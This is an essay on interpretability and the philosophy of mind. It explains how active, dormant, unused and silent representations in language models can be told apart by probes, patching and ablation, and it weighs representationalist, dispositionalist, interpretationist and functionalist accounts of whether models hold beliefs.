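# Dormant and active representations in neural networks, and causal tests for belief

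## What does it mean for a network to hold information it is not using?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training sets the important numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are right. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in this way to predict the next word of a text, and they learn many facts in the process. At any given moment, a model needs almost none of those facts. A model correcting a recipe doesn't need the location of the Eiffel Tower, but it will give the location if asked.

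Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and could guide what the network does. It is active when the network is using it and dormant when the network is not using it. The distinction matters because researchers often infer what a network is doing, or even what it believes, from the representations they find inside it, and that inference fails if those representations are dormant.

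### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. The important point is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals,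 write the result as a sum, which in words (and leaving out a rescaling step) comes to:

vector after layer *n* = starting vector + everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to the sum, a researcher can measure any one component's contribution and subtract it.

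How does a fact get from the weights into the stream? Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives a simplified account using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP combines the two names into a single feature, a direction in the stream that stands for the basketball player. Further weights link that feature to "plays basketball", which the MLP adds to the stream, and another head carries it to the last position, where the model picks its next word. The recall step is a multiplication by a grid of weights, and Beckmann points out that one can read any such multiplication as a weighted sum of the grid's rows:

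output = *x*₁ × (row 1) + *x*₂ × (row 2) + … + *x*ₙ × (row *n*)

Each *x* measures how strongly a feature is present in the current input, and each row holds what training has associated with that feature. If the text has nothing to do with Michael Jordan, the *x* for him is zero and his row adds nothing, whatever it contains. Real models spread features over many neurons, and a fact rarely has its own row, but Beckmann argues that the same links then hold between directions.

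Four tools recur in this research. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the city a landmark stands in, from a network's activations. Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or an unrelated value. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the network's behaviour in a particular way. Patching, ablation and steering all change the network's computation so that researchers can observe the effect, whereas a probe only reads the activations.

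### Occurrent and standing belief

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which many philosophers call dispositional. Similarly, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as there are conditions in which she would run one.

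On one common picture, memory works like a warehouse. A person has a standing belief when the right representation is stored, and the belief becomes occurrent when they retrieve it for use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes occurrent beliefs as those whose contents are activated, for instance in working memory.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that a network would carry its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and the weights likewise keep their contents when the network isn't running. Beckmann makes the same pairing with an example from factual recall, in which the link between Michael Jordan and basketball is stored in the weights regardless of what the model is processing.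 Neither writer presents this as a finished theory. Chalmers makes the suggestion in a pair of brief parentheses, and Beckmann leaves the details for later.

It is a good first approximation, but it assumes that any information in the activations is in use, which does not follow. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system could use, and whether anything uses it. A state can meet the first three conditions and still play no causal role in what the system does. The weights need similar distinctions, because a fact stored there can go unused for more than one reason.

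### Three kinds of dormancy

Take a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Information is **unevoked** when it is in the weights but nothing in the prompt brings it into the activations. When someone asks the model for the boiling point of water, for example, the link between the tower and the city is unevoked, and the tower's *x* in Beckmann's sum is zero. Chalmers's pairing fits this case well, and the case is the closest thing in a network to Harry's opinion of plaid ties while he is thinking about lunch.

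Information is **unused** when a probe can decode it from the activations but nothing downstream depends on it. For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and then ask where the tower is. The model can answer by copying "Paris" from the prompt, which attention heads are good at. Meanwhile, the MLPs at the first mention of "Tower" may still add the tower's location to the residual stream, as they usually do. A probe at that position would then read "Paris". That information must come from training, because this kind of model processes text from left to right and the word "Paris" has not yet appeared. But if the answer comes from the copied word, someone could change the recalled city to Rome and the model would still answer "Paris".

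A network can hold information that it does not use, though whether a particular language model does so on a particular prompt has to be tested. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovers the system's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly. But when the researchers set the energy direction to other values that occur in ordinary data, the network's prediction changed no more than it did after a matching change in a random direction. When they changed only the training objective and kept the same probe and test data, the same direction did affect the output. A high probe score therefore does not establish whether a network uses the information. This result comes from a physics predictor and does not provide an estimate of how much of a language model's activity is unused in this way.

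**Silent.** The prompt is now "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model recalls the city through its usual route, some MLPs in the middle layers. Suppose that a later layer could also supply "Paris", but does so only when the residual stream does not already point strongly towards an answer. This second pathway normally adds nothing, though it would affect the output if something activated it. Unlike in the unevoked case, the topic is in the prompt, and the pathway is idle because the middle layers have already supplied the answer.

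Researchers see something like this when they remove parts of real models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varied by input. Barez and colleagues list the "hydra effect", as this compensation is called, among the reasons that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Some instances may not involve a silent pathway in the strict sense, since a component that was already contributing might just contribute more.

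A simple ablation cannot distinguish the three cases. The answer stays the same whether the experimenter deletes the tower's link while the model is discussing boiling water, the recalled city while the model is copying, or the standby pathway while the usual route is working. A different prompt will call up the unevoked fact, and a probe will find the unused one, but deleting the standby pathway changes the answer only if the experimenter also removes the usual route. Removing the usual route alone may also leave the answer at "Paris", because the standby pathway takes over. An experimenter who read that result carelessly would class the usual route as dormant, even though it had been producing the answer.

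Chalmers's pairing counts the unused city as an occurrent attitude, which it hardly is, and doesn't distinguish the silent pathway from the unevoked fact. The same paper draws a distinction that could help fix this, between theories that base a state's content on the information it carries and theories that base it on how the system uses the state. Activations determine where information is at a given moment, but not whether the network uses it.

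### Active relative to what?

A representation is active on a given input if altering it within its normal range of values changes the output. A claim that a representation is active is incomplete if it leaves out any part of this definition.

Whether an attention head is dormant can depend on the input. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in the language model Llama 2-7B that is active on text from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code, and dormant on text from Wikipedia. Setting the output of such a head to zero on Wikipedia text leaves the model's prediction error unchanged, according to the summary of their experiment in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025). A head must divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it, even when it has nothing to contribute. A dormant head gives most of its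 attention to the first token, whose associated values are close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the network's residual stream. In a small model trained on a toy task, the pattern disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced the function that imposes the fixed total with one that does not.

Guo and colleagues apply "dormant" and "active" to an attention head rather than to a piece of information, and they judge by how much the head adds to the residual stream. This criterion differs slightly from the one above, because a head could add a lot that nothing later uses.

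Whether information counts as used also depends on which output is measured. Suppose that altering the recalled city narrows the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" without overturning it. The printed word stays the same, but the logit difference, the gap between the two words' scores, clearly shrinks. A measure can also be too sensitive. In the research notes *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, Steele points out that adding the same constant to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a raw score can move while the behaviour does not. Baker and colleagues note that some researchers count a state as used if it affects another part of the system, even if behaviour doesn't change, as when working memory holds something that turns out not to be needed.

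The choice of intervention also matters. Hu and colleagues report that the results of patching can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" keeps the stream in a condition the network might ordinarily meet, but setting thousands of activations to zero may not. Chalmers recounts a more extreme case, in which researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction *can* drive the output, but it gives no reason to think the direction was affecting the conversation beforehand, which is why the definition mentions the normal range.

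Whether a representation is active is still a factual question once a researcher has specified the input, the measure and the intervention, because the intervention either changes the output or doesn't.

### The same words

Even if researchers could settle all of this for a given model and list every representation active behind its answer, they would still face the harder question of whether the model believes that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" without really understanding it. An adult who says the same sentence about the same man believes it. The child at first does not, or at best half believes it, and a listener could not tell this difference from the sentence alone.

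Two language models could show the same contrast. Both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In one, training has only tied that string of words to that continuation. In the other, a single internal state underlies the completion, the model's advice on which city to fly to, its estimate of the distance from London, and its objection when a user places the tower in Rome. The relevant state is active in both models, and patching it changes the completion in both, so a test on that one sentence gives the same result for each.

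Some philosophers would say that whether something has beliefs depends only on its wider pattern of behaviour. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about field goals, even though we know almost nothing about what is inside his head. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are now coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, but it leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. If belief does require one, two systems can say the same words while only one of them believes what it says, and it should be possible to identify what the other lacks.

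## Can one belief be active and another dormant when both are stored in the same weights?

People often hold two beliefs and act on only one of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this can't happen in a common kind of neural network. The network spreads everything it has learned over the same weights, and every output depends on a large share of them, so there seems to be no fact about which piece of stored information produced a given output. They concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no such things as beliefs.

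The argument also casts doubt on the distinction between active and dormant representations, because language models store many facts in shared weights too. It does not hold for all networks with shared weights, and a memory with four weights shows why. It is harder to tell how much of the argument applies to a particular large network.

Connectionism is the programme in cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism is the claim that beliefs and desires don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if certain connectionist models are right about memory, then eliminativism is right about belief. They didn't argue that the models are right, and they pointed out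 that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd could use the same conditional to argue against connectionism.

They had to show that the networks contain nothing a belief could be identified with, not just that common sense is mistaken about beliefs. Ptolemy was badly mistaken about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that the planets are unreal.

### What common sense expects of a belief

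According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" that help cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this view propositional modularity.

"Semantically interpretable" means that each state has a content that explains what the state does. Someone who believes that snow delays the train, and then learns that it has snowed, will usually conclude that the train will be late. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts this general picture but adds that beliefs probably come and go in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that callers can't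 reach him.

The causal part of the definition matters most. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she can send some e-mail and where she believes she will find her research assistant. She wants to send the e-mail and to talk to the assistant. Either desire could have caused her to go, and we ordinarily think there is a fact about which one did. Perhaps only her desire to talk to the assistant caused the trip, but her desire to send e-mail would have caused it if she had not needed the assistant. In that case, the e-mail desire is much like a silent pathway in a network.

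A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed and still not used that knowledge in this inference.

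Older models of memory easily allow one belief to be active while another is dormant. In the semantic networks that psychologists drew in the 1970s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can erase one node and leave the rest alone. A search through the network may finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws". Ramsey and colleagues describe the memories that such a search leaves untouched as "dormant".

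### Networks A and B

To illustrate a different sort of memory, Ramsey and colleagues trained a very small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition is encoded as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the subject and the last eight for the predicate. For example, "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". The training set had 16 propositions, ten true (such as "Fish have gills") and six false (such as "Cats have gills"). Training stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

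The trained network also gave correct answers to some propositions outside the training set, so it was more than a list of 16 answers. It accepted "Cats have legs" after training on "Dogs have legs", and it rejected "Cats have scales".

Network A has no unit or weight reserved for the information that dogs have fur. Many weights, several hidden units and their biases (constants added to each unit's input) all contribute to the network's answer about whether dogs have fur, and each of them also contributes to its answers about other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a computation. They mean that the question has no answer, not just that the answer is hard to find.

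They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. But the weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the difference looked like the new proposition. They also used this result against the common-sense assumption that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that matters to psychology. Networks A and B both store that information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but these networks have nothing useful in common when described in terms of units and weights. In a later exchange, Ramsey partly conceded this point but maintained the argument about causes.

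Network A is a poor model of Clouseau's reasoning because it takes in one proposition and returns one number, so it never draws a conclusion from premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint, that networks of this kind are too weak to explain even short-term memory. A network that can't represent two propositions at once may lack beliefs for reasons unrelated to shared weights. But the argument was never meant to depend on this toy network, and if its central inference applied here, it would also apply to a far more capable network.

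### A hidden code, a pattern or a disposition?

The paper answers several attempts to find discrete beliefs in Network A after all.

One critic compares the network to a computer running a word processor. The machine may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, so that a person looking at them couldn't tell where the sentence was. Still, someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Perhaps networks have a similar covert code. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no argument against this possibility, and that their argument "would be seriously undermined" if someone found such a code. They reply only that the critic should give some reason to expect one. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it leaves their whole argument resting on a claim about what people will find inside networks, which they had not yet examined closely.

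Another proposal is that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (on a scale that apparently runs to 100), which together define a point in four-dimensional space. Each proposition would have its own point. The objection is that beliefs outlast these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they have rarely thought about it. Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, so on this proposal it could never hold more than one belief at once.

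The obvious repair is to treat a standing belief as a *disposition* to produce a pattern, and the pattern itself as the occurrent belief. A sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby, and Network A is likewise always disposed to reach the dogs-have-fur point when it receives that input. This anticipates Chalmers's pairing of weights with dispositional attitudes and activations with occurrent ones.

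Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last, but argue that they can't be active or dormant individually, as Clouseau's beliefs can. Suppose a network responds to the input *p* and is also disposed to respond in certain ways to *q* and to *r*. They see no clear sense in which the disposition concerning *q* helped to produce the response to *p* while the disposition concerning *r* did not, because both rest on the same weights and all those weights were involved. They call the dispositions "functionally inseparable".

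This reply is half right. A list of what a network would do with other inputs does not by itself explain what it did with this one, so anyone who equates standing beliefs with bare dispositions must also explain how one belief can be active while another is dormant. But the reply also assumes that if two dispositions share all their weights, nothing can separate their effects, and critics challenged that assumption.

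### Does sharing the hardware mean sharing the work?

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) reject the assumption that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be causally active too. They offer a small network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a simple distributed network where one can add or delete a single representation, even though no part of the network is used only for that representation.

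Ramsey replied that their model had some features that were causally discrete and others that were truly distributed, but none that were both. This is a good challenge because it clarifies the standard: a convincing counterexample would need a single feature that is spread over all the shared weights and whose effects can still be separated from those of other features.

Egan finds the same gap in Ramsey and colleagues' argument by a different route. They infer that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role because the network has no discrete, identifiable part for each proposition. This follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part, which they never argue. Egan compares the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even if biochemistry has no use for the particular structure that realises it. Biochemists had in fact traced the disease to one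 changed amino acid in the 1950s, but Egan's logic doesn't depend on the example. The objection defends the existence of beliefs, but it gives no way to find out which of two beliefs was active on a given occasion.

In *Radical Ascent*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1991) proposed a counterfactual test that doesn't depend on finding a belief in a particular part of the network. By this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose somebody sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. So the crash belief was a cause and the cat belief wasn't, however thoroughly the brain mixes the two in storage.

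In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a reply published alongside Clark's paper, Stich returns to the Clouseau example. Even if the belief about the train produced the inference and the belief about the hotel did nothing, Clouseau might have drawn the same inference without the train belief, by remembering the hotel instead. In that case, Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several sufficient reasons for a conclusion. The same problem arises when someone ablates one part of a network and another part can replace it.

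I would not take Stich's objection as a defence of the original argument, though.

It shows that one test can miss the cause, but a better test that looks at what contributed on the actual occasion may still be possible. By then Stich had also come to doubt that "there are no beliefs" follows from "common sense says many false things about beliefs". That inference needs a theory of what the word "belief" refers to, and Stich suspected that no theory of reference settles such cases.

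### A memory with four weights

An associative memory stores key-value pairs and returns a value when given its key. In this example, each key and each value consists of two numbers. The key (1, 1) stands for the Eiffel Tower and (1, −1) for the Colosseum. The value (3, 1) stands for Paris and (1, 3) for Rome.

Storing a pair means multiplying each number in the value by each number in the key, then halving the results to allow for the length of the keys. This gives four weights per fact. Adding the two sets together gives *W* = ½*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + ½*v*₂*k*₂ᵀ, where *k* stands for a key and *v* for a value.

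| Weight | From the Paris fact | From the Rome fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second input to first output | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| First input to second output | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second input to second output | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The memory contains only the totals, and every total mixes both facts. When the input is the Colosseum, (1, −1), the first output is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. Together they give (1, 3), which represents Rome.

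All four weights took part in that calculation, but the Paris fact contributed 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the first output and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the second. If the memory had stored the Eiffel Tower with Madrid instead, the answer for the Colosseum would have been the same. The Paris fact is therefore dormant on this input, and specifically unevoked, while the Rome fact is active, even though no weight is specific to either fact, so the inference that Forster and Saidel attacked is false.

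The memory can also forget a fact. Subtracting the "Paris" column from the totals changes all four weights. The memory then returns (0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower but still returns (1, 3) for the Colosseum, so it has lost only one fact, like Henry after his nap. Some methods for editing single facts in language models make changes of much the same form. This also somewhat weakens the comparison between Networks A and B, because adding one fact can change every weight.

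The example seems to meet Ramsey's challenge. The Paris fact is a pattern across all four weights, so it is as distributed as anything in this memory could be, yet one can remove that pattern or leave it idle. Ramsey and colleagues had already agreed that a sentence scattered over a computer's memory is stored discretely if someone could erase it alone. This counts against a defender of the challenge who insists that only a separate piece of hardware is discrete.

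### When keys overlap

The clean result depends on the choice of keys. The Eiffel Tower's key and the Colosseum's key are at right angles: multiply them number by number, add up, and the total is zero. For any input (*a*, *b*), the output is

(*a* + *b*)/2 × Paris + (*a* − *b*)/2 × Rome

The input (1, 0) overlaps equally with both keys, so the output is (2, 2), half of Paris and half of Rome. The input (1, 0.8) gives nine-tenths of Paris and one-tenth of Rome. Activity therefore comes in degrees, and an output may depend mostly on one fact and partly on another. This is consistent with the ordinary view of belief, on which Clouseau might have used both beliefs.

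Keys made of two numbers have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third fact would interfere with at least one of the others. In Network A, every input string begins with 11, so no two of its propositions have keys at right angles. If it were a simple memory of this type, each stored proposition would add something to the answer about every other. This overlap can be useful, since the network presumably came to accept "Cats have legs" because similar inputs get similar answers. But it also means that many stored propositions may each have contributed a small share of that answer. In a larger network, a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. How much the facts in it actually interfere has to be measured.

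The example also assumes that contributions add. Each fact's share can be read off because the outputs are plain sums, but most networks also contain units that respond nonlinearly to a sum. For example, a unit might switch on only when its input passes 1. If two facts each supply 0.6, the unit needs both. If each supplies 1.2, removing either one leaves the unit on, because each is sufficient by itself, like Clouseau's two grounds. We can still say how much each fact supplied, but not how to divide the credit for switching the unit on. A transformer's residual stream is a sum, which helps, but the MLPs that write to it are nonlinear.

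A subtler problem gives Ramsey and colleagues their best remaining argument. The same four weights could have come from storing a different pair of facts, (1, 0) with (2, 2) and (0, 1) with (1, −1). On that description, presenting the Colosseum draws on both facts at once, and the weights don't determine which description is right. The problem is worse in the Clouseau example. If "the hotel is closed" is stored under (1, 1) and "the train is out of service" under (1, −1), both with the value "the butler is lying", the weights are the same as for a single fact stored under (1, 0). The weights therefore don't show that two grounds were stored, although one could still subtract either and leave the other.

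So the stored facts depend not only on the weights but also on which inputs the system receives and what those inputs stand for. Both were stipulated in the example, but in a trained network researchers have to discover them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to address the general problem of what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over given representations. Roughly, a simple causal description is true of a complicated network if changing a state in the description has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. This lets researchers test for the covert code of 1990, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one for every fact or that only one description will pass.

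### Active and latent memories in infants

Psychologists who built connectionist models had their own reasons to separate what is in the weights from what is in the activations. One was the "A-not-B error", which Jean Piaget described in infants. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the infant reaches for it there. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. In *Infant Perseveration and Implications for Object Permanence Theories*, Munakata (1998) built a network that makes the same error.

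The explanation relies on two kinds of memory, which Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist Models of Development*, call latent and active. A latent representation is a change in the connection weights, built up by past experience. An active representation is a pattern of activation that the network sustains after the stimulus has gone. Each reach to A strengthens the weights that favour A. When the toy is moved to B, the network has an active trace of B, but it still reaches for A unless the trace lasts through the delay and is strong enough to outweigh the accumulated bias. LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A-not-B Task* explains that, in the model, growing older means having stronger connections among the units that sustain the trace, so "older" networks hold on to B for longer.

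"Latent" and "active" memory do not correspond to "dormant" and "active" as used here. When the infant reaches for A, the latent memory stored in the weights is controlling the reach, so it is in use. The "active" memory of B is present in the activations but does not determine where the infant reaches.

Infants sometimes look at B even while reaching for A. Munakata's network does this too. Its gaze system updates more often than its reaching system, because infants in these experiments can look far more often than they can reach, so a weak trace of B can direct its gaze without directing its reach. Similarly, three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour keep doing so when told to switch to shape, yet they can correctly say where the trucks go in the shape game. *Active Versus Latent Representations* (Morton and Munakata, 2002) models this as well. The question about trucks creates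 no conflict between the rules, so a weak representation of the new rule is enough to answer it. A card showing a red truck does create a conflict, and the weak representation can't override the habit of sorting by colour.

Reproducing an error doesn't show that a model works as children do. Infants also repeat the error when nothing is hidden. For example, they pull the wrong one of two towels when the toy is in plain sight on the other, so a fading memory of the hiding place can't fully explain the error. Munakata's group extended the approach to such cases by modeling visible information as too weak to overcome the habit. Munakata and McClelland discuss a rival account from Thelen and colleagues, which adds memories and present stimuli together as the same kind of quantity and doesn't separate weights from activations. Still, the card-sorting model shows how one network can contain a rule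 strong enough to produce the right words but too weak to guide the sorting.

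## What would make an internal state a belief?

A three-year-old may be able to say where the trucks go under a new card-sorting rule but still sort by colour. The simulation of this task doesn't settle whether the child believes the new rule, even though the modellers know every weight and activation in their network, because the answer also depends on what a belief is.

Philosophers have four main accounts of belief. The accounts differ on whether belief depends on the believer's internal states, and therefore on whether patching and ablation could show that a network believes something.

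### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it and using that representation in a particular way. If one person believes that it is raining, another hopes so, and a third supposes so for the sake of argument, all three may have the same representation but use it differently. Jerry Fodor, who did most to develop this view, used the image of a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold copies of the same inner sentence.

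Fodor also proposed conditions that a theory must meet to count as positing beliefs and desires. The theory must posit states that have content and cause things. Common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must also be largely true of these states, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers these conditions in asking whether AI systems have beliefs and desires.

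Dormant beliefs are easy to explain on this account, because the representation stays in memory when nothing is using it. The account also separates failures of storage from failures of access. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old colleague's name may be unable to recall it but still recognise it on a list, so the name is in memory but fewer processes can reach it. Representationalists can similarly say that the card-sorting child has both rules in separate "fragments" of memory, and that speech draws on one while sorting draws on the other. The philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example of fragmented belief. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

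For representationalists, a belief is a real internal state that an experimenter could find and alter, so interventions come closest to being decisive on this view. But a single patching result is not enough, because a supposition also affects what a system goes on to say. An experimenter who changes a state and sees the output change may have found a supposition rather than a belief. Some representationalists define the belief relation by how people acquire, store and revise beliefs. On that definition, the experimenter would also have to show that evidence can create the state and counterevidence can remove it.

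### Dispositionalism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel roughly as a typical believer would. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want a beer, and will say yes if a guest asks whether there is any. They will also conclude that they needn't stop at the shop (a cognitive disposition), and would be surprised to find the fridge empty (a phenomenal one).

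Few people match the whole pattern, so there are in-between cases. A driver reads an e-mail saying that a bridge is closed, but sets off towards it the next morning and remembers the e-mail only on arriving. Schwitzgebel would say that the driver sort of believed that the bridge was closed, and that once we have described all the driver's dispositions, there is nothing more to find out. He would say the same about the child with the cards.

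On this dispositional view, interventions on a network are, strictly speaking, irrelevant to whether it has beliefs. An octopus with a completely different internal organisation could believe that there is beer in the fridge if it had the right dispositions. Interventions could still help researchers predict what a model would do in untested situations. Language models may not feel surprise or anything else, in which case they would lack the dispositions that involve feelings. *AI Wellbeing* questions whether belief requires those dispositions, noting that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that including them explains more than cognitive dispositions would alone.

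Representationalists object that dispositions can't cause what beliefs cause. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Similarly, if Clouseau infers from the state of the trains that the butler is lying, some event involving his belief about the trains has to occur in his head. A dispositionalist can reply that the physical basis of the disposition is the cause. In the four-weight memory, for example, the disposition to answer "Paris" rests on a pattern that one can subtract from the weights. If the basis always turned out to be a representation like this, the two sides would have much less to argue about, although they would still disagree about the octopus.

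### Interpretationism

According to interpretationists, a system has certain beliefs and desires if an interpreter who assumes it is roughly rational can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing them to it. Chalmers distinguishes two versions of this view by the evidence the interpreter may use. Donald Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about the subject, including what goes on in the brain. Intervening on a system's internal states therefore provides useful evidence only on Lewis's version.

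Daniel Dennett, who also worked mainly from behaviour, described a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented the idea that the queen should come out early. The habit was a side effect of rules about other things. An experimenter would find no representation of the belief to patch, though Dennett would still regard the description as a good one. Fodor replied that representationalism requires an explicit representation only when an attitude occurs as a step in a mental process, and the program never takes a step like "get the queen out now, because early is best".

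*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes an experiment based on interpretationism. The researchers gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a response to a bet. They then used a statistical model to infer a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and to predict the remaining answers from that number.

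For the most capable models, these predictions put a pair of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate. Using two numbers per case instead of one didn't detectably improve them. For anyone who accepts interpretationism, these results are strong evidence of belief about these questions. They don't show that any single activation inside the network corresponds to the number.

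### Functionalism

Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what it leads the system to do. Unlike a dispositionalist, a functionalist can say that two systems with the same outward behaviour have different beliefs if their internal states interact differently. Interventions measure causal roles directly, but each experiment tests only one causal link.

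Whether an internal state counts as a belief depends heavily on how the role of belief is specified. Lewis wanted to collect the platitudes of folk psychology and look for whatever states make them true. Psychofunctionalists take the role from scientific psychology instead. *AI Wellbeing* applies both approaches to language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and that keep records in ordinary language. Their designers meant these records to work as beliefs and desires do according to folk psychology, so Lewis's version more or less directly allows language agents to have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist may deny that they do, because their internal workings are so unlike those of humans. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a lean notion of belief, on which a model that satisfies a suitable functional definition has a genuine mental state, even if that state lacks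 the experience or the rich connections of a human belief.

Here is how the four accounts would treat some of the cases described earlier:

| Account | A fact that the current prompt does not evoke | A recalled city that nothing downstream uses | A model that can only complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | A belief, if the network stores it in the right way | A representation, but that alone doesn't make it a belief | No belief |
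| Dispositionalism | A belief, if the model would act on it when it mattered | Irrelevant, unless it affects behaviour on other prompts | One disposition out of many, so hardly a belief |
| Interpretationism | A belief, if attributing it predicts behaviour | Irrelevant for Davidson, a minor fact for Lewis | Too little behaviour to interpret |
| Functionalism | A belief, if it would play the right role when evoked | Not playing the role here, though it may elsewhere | No belief, since most of the role is missing |

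None of these accounts, including the behavioural ones, treats a single verbal disposition as a belief. Dispositionalists think the model in the last column lacks the other behaviour that would go with the belief, while representationalists think it lacks an internal state that would explain that behaviour. In a similar dispute over speakers' tacit knowledge of grammar, Gareth Evans and Martin Davies held that a single inner state must underlie a family of abilities.

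### Too many standing beliefs

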